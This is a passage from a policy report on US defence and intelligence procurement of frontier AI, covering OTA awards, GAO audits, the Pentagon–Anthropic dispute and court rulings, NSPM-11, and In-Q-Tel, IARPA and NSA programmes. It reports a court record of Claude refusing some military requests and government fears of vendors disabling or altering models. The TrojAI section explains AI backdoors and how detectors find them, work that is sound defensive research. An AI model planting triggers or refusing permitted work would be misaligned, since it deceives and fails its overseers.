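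The February agreement seems more likely to be separate from the 2025 OTA than an amendment to it, though OpenAI's public statements don't make this clear. CNA treats it as a new contract, and the 2025 OTA's record, last modified a month after the February agreement, shows no significant new funding.

The law could have made some of the 2025 work secret earlier. If the Pentagon had given OpenAI's engineers a classified list of weaknesses in a military network while they were building a cyber-defence prototype, the engineers would have needed clearances from then on, and any output that revealed the weaknesses would also have been classified. Neither signing the OTA nor receiving a later production award would have had that effect, since a prototype can be classified from its first day and a production system can remain unclassified for its whole life.

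OpenAI can reach production under the 2025 agreement only if it completes its prototype successfully and the CDAO decides it wants more. If the agreement provides for a follow-on, the office could then award a production OTA or a standard contract without inviting other companies to bid. As of early October 2026, neither side appears to have announced such an award. The Pentagon may not need one, because it can buy finished models through Amazon and made further agreements for its classified networks in May 2026. OpenAI's technology can therefore spread through the department without the prototype agreement growing.

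Either side can stop before production. Officials told GAO that how some Army weapons projects proceed will depend partly on whether the nontraditional firms involved are able and willing to work under standard contracts.

The Pentagon and other agencies used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). A dispute over Anthropic's usage limits then led to what Fortune called the "apparent cancellation" of its Pentagon contracts. Claude had reached classified systems through Palantir and Amazon, so ending Anthropic's other transaction agreement would not have removed Claude from those systems.

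### What auditors found

Auditors mainly criticize the Pentagon for spending heavily through OTAs without knowing what happens to the prototypes. Its obligations through prototype and production OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO. About $2 billion of the 2024 total went to production. The department can count production OTAs in the federal procurement database, but it has no reliable way to identify the standard contracts that resulted from prototypes.

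The Pentagon has tried to count these contracts by hand. GAO identified 48 apparent standard production contracts of this kind from information in the Pentagon's report to Congress for fiscal year 2023. Only seven were such contracts, and most of the others were themselves OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form they sent to contracting staff. They restored the field the following year, too late for GAO to judge whether the data had improved.

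If the CDAO turned OpenAI's prototype agreement into a standard production contract, the public database might not link the two awards, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell that the larger contract had skipped a second competition.

GAO found further gaps in the records of awards made through consortia, which are groups of companies that a management organisation runs for the government. In 395 of 2,431 records from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, officials named the management organisation as the company doing the work. The CDAO made the four AI awards directly to named companies, which avoids that problem, though readers still have to find out who AIQ Phase is.

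The Pentagon also does not know how much OTA money reaches nontraditional contractors, the firms it most wants to attract. About 94% of its OTA obligations in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, some $59 billion, went to agreements that reported significant participation by such firms. But an agreement can count with only one such firm, even if that firm is a subcontractor. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman were among the ten largest recipients.

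An earlier GAO audit examined how officials approved prototype agreements in fiscal years 2016 to 2018. Of the 11 agreements it reviewed closely, two had not gone through the proper higher-level review before award, according to HSToday. That sample is too small to estimate an error rate for the whole department. The 2025 findings are more serious because they concern the department's own totals. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's 2025 recommendations, one of which called for a systematic way to track standard production contracts that follow prototypes.

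### Speed and scrutiny

Supporters value OTAs mainly for speed. Space Force officials told GAO that oral presentations and a simpler selection process cut two to three months from a selection they had expected to take five months. That is an advantage for frontier AI, since a model can be out of date within a year of release. But this was only one software project, and the same officials did not expect to award production until 2028.

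OTAs also attract companies that dislike ordinary defence contracts. Firms have told GAO that they worry about intellectual property, long waits for an award and the cost of a special accounting system. A developer like Anthropic has good reason to worry about intellectual property. But by mid-2025 all four developers were already pursuing defence customers, so the Pentagon did not need OTAs to overcome a general reluctance to sell. OTAs were useful because they made experimental work easier to arrange, whereas the Pentagon could have bought finished chatbots as commercial products under ordinary rules.

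The Trump administration made OTAs the default for many software projects in March 2025, and the president ordered a broader preference for them in April. *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), by GovWin, a company that sells information about government contracts, found no real increase in OTA spending or use by that December.

Many officials prefer standard contracts once they start buying in quantity. Of 18 weapons projects that GAO selected, ten had moved or planned to move from prototype OTAs to standard contracts without using the follow-on power. Officials wanted to see contractors' costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. The sample does not represent the whole department, and software is very different from weapons, but the same concern applies to AI. A fixed price protects the Pentagon from a developer's cost overruns, but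 without cost data officials have less basis for judging whether the price is fair.

The award to xAI raises the most doubt about competition. The federal record for AIQ Phase lists the agreement as competed under "full & open" procedures but doesn't give the number of bidders. According to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, which relays NBC News reporting, xAI was a last-minute addition to the programme. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead at the CDAO, said there had been no talks with xAI before he left in March 2025, and a former contracting official said the award "came out of nowhere". Neither statement proves the selection was improper, because a company can enter late and still have a competitive product.

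Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the award that September, citing Grok's antisemitic posts and misinformation, xAI's access to sensitive government data, and the possibility that Musk was benefiting improperly from his time in government (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). A published comparison of the bids would help show whether Musk benefited improperly, but the award notice gives only basic terms.

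A weak competition in 2025 would have done little financial harm, because only $2 million was committed to each company. It would matter much more if the CDAO used its follow-on power. Any of the four developers that completed its prototype could win a far larger production award with no rival bidder, based on a selection that outsiders have never been able to examine.

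## Commercial models on classified networks and the dispute with Anthropic

Four developers had prototype agreements with the Pentagon by July 2025, but only one of their models, Anthropic's Claude, had reached the department's classified work by the end of that year. A few months later the Pentagon moved to remove Claude from its systems because Anthropic would not drop two limits on its use. The dispute shows fairly well what the government can do to a developer that refuses its terms and what it probably can't do.

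### Getting a model onto the network

The Pentagon assigns its cloud environments an "Impact Level" based on how sensitive their data is. Level 5 allows data up to controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Classified data needs Level 6, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Much military AI use needs neither Level 6 nor Level 7. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, runs at Level 5, and the Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users in its first five months.

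Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance for this work after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Each new Claude model must also pass security tests and evaluations by the cloud provider and the Pentagon. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

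The developer can then either hand over a copy of the model or run it in a secure cloud and sell access. Anthropic gives copies of Claude Gov, its version for national security users, to the Pentagon or to a main contractor such as Palantir. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model doesn't learn from use, so to update it, Anthropic trains a replacement and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore relies on the customer's promise to follow its usage limits and has no direct way to check compliance.

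OpenAI kept more control under its February 2026 agreement. It supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack" of classifiers and other safeguards, which it can update. OpenAI engineers with clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI argues that this arrangement lets it verify for itself that the Pentagon respects its limits. Whether it can do so depends on how much of the classified traffic those employees may read, which OpenAI has not specified. A cleared engineer who saw a violation also could not freely describe it to an uncleared executive.

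### The May 2026 agreements

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks: SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the group as a mix of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure providers. He said the Pentagon had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that its one partner, by which he plainly meant Anthropic, had not wanted to work on the department's terms.

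The Pentagon said only that the eight companies would "provide resources to deploy" AI on secret networks, so the announcement does not show that all eight had AI running there that month. DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had full authorisation, and the department did not answer its questions.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the expansion "long overdue". She said that much of the department's work is paperwork, and that people who can compare several models will learn sooner how much they differ. She also warned that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines.

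All eight agreements are for "lawful operational use". On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to put very similar wording, "any lawful use", in every contract for AI services. Under this standard, the company adds no limits beyond those set by law. The argument for it is that elected governments should decide how an army fights, and the argument against it is that the law may not yet cover what AI can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records lawfully, and a model could turn millions of them into profiles of individual people, which no team of analysts would have had time to do.

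### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI is the only one of the three to have published substantial extracts from its contract. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules. On 2 March OpenAI announced an extra clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them through commercially bought data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

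The surveillance clause is the stronger protection because it names a practice that the Pentagon might otherwise have considered lawful. But it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it may not apply to information an analyst collects by accident.

The weapons clause mostly repeats existing rules, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they change later. But the published extracts give a date of issue for only one policy, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and they cite it in a passage about testing. The requirement for human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. The missing date could matter soon because NSPM-11 has ordered an update of the directive.

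OpenAI also relies on keeping its model in the cloud. It believes fully autonomous weapons would need models installed on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone, and it will not install them there. This restriction makes such weapons harder to build, but a weapon with a dependable data link could still take instructions from a distant server. In what The Information published as an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

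Much less is known about Google's and xAI's terms. The Pentagon applied the "lawful operational use" standard to both Google and SpaceX, and Hegseth's January order is consistent with this. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published clauses like OpenAI's. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, but that doesn't show whether either company accepted or wanted them.

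### Two limits and a deadline

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's defence terms were already fairly permissive, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

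Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei said both limits came from knowing how the models fail, and denied that he was second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly worried that Claude or Anthropic might fail it during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. The appeals court record described Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted descriptions of violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon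 Procurement Law* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Pentagon in this dispute, stressed the "operational uncertainty" of depending on such a vendor (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

The phone call is the best of these examples, since nobody could run missile defence that way. But the call concerned exceptions to two bans, and the Pentagon could have used another company's model for those tasks. The questioned operation is weaker evidence, because Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin saw no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

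Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

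Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then posted on X that no one doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

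### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal in early March under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both on 9 March. The cases went to different courts, which have so far ruled in opposite ways.

The case before Lin in San Francisco concerned section 3252 of Title 10. Congress wrote that law in 2010 because it was concerned about attacks through the global technology supply chain. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. On 26 March, Lin blocked the government's measures, and on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

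Government lawyers had by then backed away from their central technical claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was about trust, and the Pentagon had undermined it. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Lin also held that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to impose his wider boycott, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it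 liked.

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It concerned section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 supply chain security law. The law refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and the threats it lists include someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 8 April, with the United States at war with Iran, the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

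On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

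The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the rulings are compatible on the two statutes. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin thought the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon had only responded to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms. The Pentagon did want those terms, but Michael's own memo makes it hard to believe that the criticism played no part.

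The majority also read section 4713 very broadly, taking "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Nearly every software company arranges what its product will and won't do. Anthropic argues that the law now potentially reaches every government contractor, and CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The Pentagon would still have to show a national security risk, which is probably not a concern for the maker of a word processor but is more of one for an AI developer that trains its model to refuse certain military requests.

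On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence.

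For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he also complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans are much wider than the two Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations.

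### Could the government compel a developer?

None of these rulings required Anthropic to supply anything. Hegseth had threatened both to exclude the company and to compel it to supply Claude, and Lin remarked on how oddly the two threats fit together. Excluding the company implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while compelling it implies that Claude is essential to national security.

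| Instrument | Can it make a developer supply a model? | Can it make a developer alter one? |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause | Only once the developer has signed, and only what the contract promises | Only if the contract requires it |
| Supply chain exclusion (sections 3252 and 4713) | No, it removes the supplier | No, though the threat may persuade |
| Defense Production Act | Probably, for a model the developer already sells | Doubtful |
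| NSPM-11 | No, it gives orders to agencies | No, though agencies can refuse to buy |

The Defense Production Act is the only one of these that could bind an unwilling developer. The law dates from the Korean War and lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and perform them ahead of other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress must periodically renew most of these powers. Hegseth did not carry out his threat, so no court has decided how these powers apply to an AI model.

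The government would have its strongest case if it ordered Claude Gov as Anthropic already sells it. Anthropic can clearly fill such an order, and the act was written to give the government priority on manufacturers' output. The government would have a weaker case for an order that removed the two limits, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that both limits were established terms, since it had sold Claude to the Pentagon with them. The government could answer that the act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, and either side might win.

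An order to retrain Claude, for example to select targets without hesitation, looks much weaker. The same rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic doesn't supply that model. The act's priority power also excludes employment contracts, so a president who ordered the company to do the work could not use that power to make its engineers stay and do it. A reluctant team could probably deliver a model that met the specification but worked badly.

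Compulsion would also have given the Pentagon less than it seems. It already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, and it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Compulsion would have added a legal right to use the models without the two limits, and access to newer models.

Exclusion puts pressure on a company through its other customers. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The company still did very well, going public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures within a month, and a smaller developer might have given in before a court could act.

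### NSPM-11 and the power to correct a model

Three months after designating Anthropic, the administration turned its position into general policy in NSPM-11. The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to rewrite their procurement procedures so they can take on new models from several vendors. It also orders plans for high-security computing centres and an AI test range, and exchanges for sharing data and models across separate networks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as the strategy of a government that cannot build frontier models as well as private companies can, and so tries to shape its relationship with them.

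The memorandum's rule against vendor interference covers any capability to prevent the use of a system, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether approval can excuse all of these or only modification. If only modification, a vendor could not keep the ability to disable a model, even with the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* takes the more lenient view, that a vendor may disable a model if the government agrees.

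The order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies does not seem to apply to a single refusal to sell. It does cover subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through Palantir or a cloud provider. Agencies can use temporary waivers for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Agencies could therefore keep working with a company the Pentagon has excluded. Officials were discussing cybersecurity uses of Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, within weeks of the designation.

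The ban on interference changes very little for a developer that hands over copies of its models, as Anthropic does, because the developer can no longer interfere with them. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the ban. A classifier that blocks a soldier's request arguably prevents use of the system, and an update that makes the model refuse more often may degrade or materially modify it, though the memorandum does not define "materially". OpenAI and the Pentagon could solve this by agreeing in advance which kinds of update need approval, but OpenAI would then not have "full control" over its safety stack.

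Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes invents a source when it summarises long intelligence reports. In its commercial service, the developer can add a filter that day and install a repaired model when one is ready. On a classified network, it has to tell the agency, deliver a new version and wait while officials test it. Analysts keep using the faulty model in the meantime unless the agency suspends it. Commercial customers will find many of the model's faults first, but the developer may be slow to learn of those that appear only in classified work, because it may not be able to see the prompts.

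There are good reasons to delay updates. An attacker could use one to get in, and a hacked developer able to change a military model overnight would be a far worse problem than an invented source. Commanders also need a model to behave as it did in exercises. Delaying updates also bears on the appeals court's worry about Anthropic altering Claude, because Anthropic could do so only through a new version. Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss such a change. The government might reasonably have said that testers can't try everything and could easily miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

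A contract could reduce the delay without letting the developer shut the model off. The developer could promise to report serious faults within a day, and the agency could name an official who must then decide quickly whether to install the fix, return to an earlier version or suspend the model. NSPM-11 does not require either step. It calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines partly as the ability to "take corrective action as needed", but it lets agencies decide how quickly they must act on a developer's warning.

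## Investment, research funding and partnerships from intelligence agencies

The Pentagon mostly pays for access to models that developers have already built. Intelligence agencies can also get involved earlier, while a company is still developing its product or researchers are working on a problem. They invest through In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm, fund research through IARPA, an intelligence research agency, and offer security help through a centre at the NSA. A developer can refuse all three. The investment and research money goes mainly to small companies and research teams, whereas the NSA works directly with frontier developers.

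### In-Q-Tel

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel (now IQT) in 1999 to get technology from Silicon Valley start-ups that had no interest in government contracts, as the lawyer Jeffrey Smith (2014) explained in a presentation to the National Academies. The firm works under a five-year charter and an annual contract. According to IQT's *our history*, it is a tax-exempt non-profit that invests taxpayers' money but is not part of the CIA or the government. Fortune (2025) put IQT's assets at roughly $1 billion and its staff at nearly 200. Fortune also reported that IQT contracts only with the federal government, but the firm lists the British and Australian intelligence communities among its partners.

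In-Q-Tel usually invests in one of two ways. In a "work programme", it pays a company $500,000 to $3 million under a development and licensing agreement to adapt its technology for intelligence and defence agencies. For example, if a start-up sells a tool that finds faults in AI-written code, In-Q-Tel might pay for a version that runs on a network with no internet connection, which agencies could then license. It can also buy a small stake, typically for $250,000 to $500,000, and become a board observer, who can normally attend board meetings but not vote. In-Q-Tel (2024), a set of slides about its approach, describes it as a "non-controlling investor" that invests alongside venture capital firms and gives governments early access to new technology.

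In-Q-Tel's best-known success is Keyhole, a mapping company that wanted to build a tool for the Pentagon's mapping agency. In-Q-Tel invested in 2003, and by its own account the agency was using Keyhole's technology within weeks to support American troops in Iraq. The technology still became a mass-market product after Google acquired Keyhole and launched a commercial version, Google Earth, in 2005.

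In-Q-Tel gets a small stake in the company, and its partner agencies get to see the technology early and often get a licence to use it. In-Q-Tel has real influence over the version it pays for, but much less over the rest of the company's work. That version could meet the ownership test for classification if the company makes it for the government, although this is less clear because In-Q-Tel is a private intermediary.

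### IARPA

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, funds teams to research problems it chooses. IARPA describes each problem in a "broad agency announcement", and researchers send in proposals. The teams it selects do the research while separate teams test the results.

IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with trojans, which are hidden changes that make an AI model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. For example, an attacker could tamper with the training data of a model that detects network intrusions so that the model ignores any traffic containing a secret pattern. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA briefed potential applicants in February 2019, published the announcement that May and started work in 2020.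 In 2022 it added a second phase on removing trojans as well as detecting them.

The research teams came from universities and organisations such as SRI International, a non-profit research institute. They submitted detectors as packaged software, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, hosted a public leaderboard of the results, and the programme released datasets so outsiders could work on the problem.

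The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but worked best on small models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct the input that sets off the trojan. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the test models grew.

Neither method is reliable enough to certify a model as safe. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. When testers then tried the same detectors on a small set of models whose triggers worked less consistently, performance fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that resemble trojans, such as associating cows with grass. Nobody found a way to guarantee that a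 trojan was completely gone.

TrojAI had little to do with frontier development. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all, and frontier models are far larger. The teams could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in February 2023. That decision by a frontier developer shaped the intelligence community's research, but there is much less sign that the research influenced frontier developers.

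The programme gave agencies knowledge and tools, but no stake in a developer or early access to its models. Because the government paid for the research, officials might have been able to classify some of it. IARPA instead ran public challenge rounds and published the datasets and a final report. It could decide differently for another programme, particularly one studying how to attack foreign models.

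### Whether the money steers frontier developers

The sums In-Q-Tel spends are tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Its work programmes usually cost at most $3 million, an amount OpenAI took in in less than three hours in mid-2025. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, In-Q-Tel's entire assets would have bought about 0.05% of the company at its market value.

A few million dollars may pay for most of a year's work at a company with ten employees, and it comes with a possible customer. In-Q-Tel also says that other investors value its record of finding promising start-ups, so its involvement may bring in more private money. These incentives could easily lead a small company to build features for an intelligence agency when it would otherwise have skipped them.

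The claim that this sponsorship steers frontier developers is much weaker. Even if In-Q-Tel invests before a company becomes large, as it did with Keyhole, a small, non-controlling stake gives it little say over what the company does once it has grown. Today's leading developers are already far too big to need the money. Research grants might influence developers more slowly, by drawing academics towards certain problems and training people whom developers later hire. That effect is hard to measure, and TrojAI's organisers say they engaged the wider research community less than they had hoped.

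Intelligence agencies' information is more useful to a frontier developer than their money. The NSA, for example, knows things about foreign hackers that a developer cannot buy elsewhere.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA created its AI Security Center in 2023. SecurityWeek reported that this followed an agency study highlighting the need to protect AI models from theft and sabotage. The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new name is consistent with a September 2026 presidential order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

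The centre is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies by 2024. Its head, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that she was also forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies. Some of the AI centre's work is public, such as the advice on protecting training data described in HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*. The centre can also give individual companies more specific help. For example, if NSA analysts learned that foreign hackers were preparing to steal a developer's weights, the agency could give the developer the technical details needed to block them. Those details might be unclassified even if the NSA's method of obtaining them was secret.

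The centre's stated purpose is to protect AI in national security systems and in the defence industrial base, meaning the companies that supply the military. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 extended its work to "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", whoever uses them. The White House gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies through the centre. The partnerships may include:

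- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- help with personnel vetting;
- joint security research that companies "cannot undertake alone";
- better physical and digital protection for data centres;
- technical support similar to that for defence suppliers.

Under the last item, a developer could receive security help from a defence contractor without selling anything to the military. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the whole effort as voluntary, and section 4(c) does not give the government a share of the company or its models.

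The threats named in section 4(c) include "malicious distillation", in which someone queries a model many times and uses the answers to train a copy. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that in April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale. A developer can see suspicious accounts on its own service, and the NSA may know who is behind them, so both benefit from sharing information.

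Threat sharing doesn't have to reveal much about a developer's research, but joint testing and joint research can. Suppose NSA staff use a secret hacking method in a red-team exercise and break into the servers that hold a model's weights. The developer needs to know about the weakness, but a full report would expose the method, so the NSA might classify the report and show it only to employees with clearances. Those employees would have to get the weakness fixed without telling their colleagues everything they knew. Joint research also gives the agencies some influence over which security problems a developer studies, and the findings could become classified. The Commerce Department already offers developers a civilian alternative for some of this testing, and its agreements also allow work in classified environments, according to NIST (2026).

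The vetting provision could affect a developer's staff the most. It addresses a real problem because, as Reese and colleagues warn, people with legitimate access can steal weights or plant trojans more easily than outsiders can. An employer can check references and court records but can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign spy agency.

NSPM-11 mentions only "assisting with personnel vetting", without specifying which employees the government may check, what standard it should apply or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. An agency might just teach a company to run better background checks. It might also search its own files and advise the company not to hire someone, without revealing why. The company could legally ignore that advice in most cases, but few would want to have to justify hiring someone the NSA had warned them about. This would give the government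 considerable influence over who builds frontier models, including at companies that do no defence work. Passing such a check would not amount to a security clearance.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA also wants to use frontier models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He confirmed many conversations with frontier developers but did not say which models the NSA uses or whether any company had given it an unreleased one.

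Several news organisations have reported that the NSA uses Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. No official confirms that the NSA uses Mythos in the public statements these outlets quote. The Pentagon's Emil Michael came closest in May, when he told CNBC that the model was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was dealing with it, but he did not mention the NSA.

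The first report came from Axios in April. Two unnamed sources said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic had restricted to around 40 organisations, and one of them said its use was spreading within the Defense Department. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

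In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* both repeat this account without independently confirming it. According to The Decoder, the engineers were adapting the model and supporting its use, but it was unclear whether they took part in live operations.

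The New York Times gave a more cautious account in August, which Defense One summarises. Current and former officials said that the NSA had obtained exceptions with Anthropic and was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

The NSA has very likely used Mythos, since three newsrooms reported it over four months, though some of their sources may overlap. The claim about offensive operations is less certain, because the New York Times account supports only testing whether the model can find a weakness in a foreign network, not using it to break in. The Financial Times is the only source for the claim about embedded engineers.

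If these reports are right, the NSA is a customer with early access to Mythos, a restricted model, and perhaps has some influence over how Anthropic's engineers adapt it. None of the reports suggests that the NSA owns any part of Mythos. As with any licensed model, the NSA could classify its use of Mythos and any version Anthropic adapted for the agency.

The reported arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against the company. The six-month phase-out could explain why an office kept using an older Claude model, but not why the NSA would adopt a new one. Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, still did not have access to Mythos in April.

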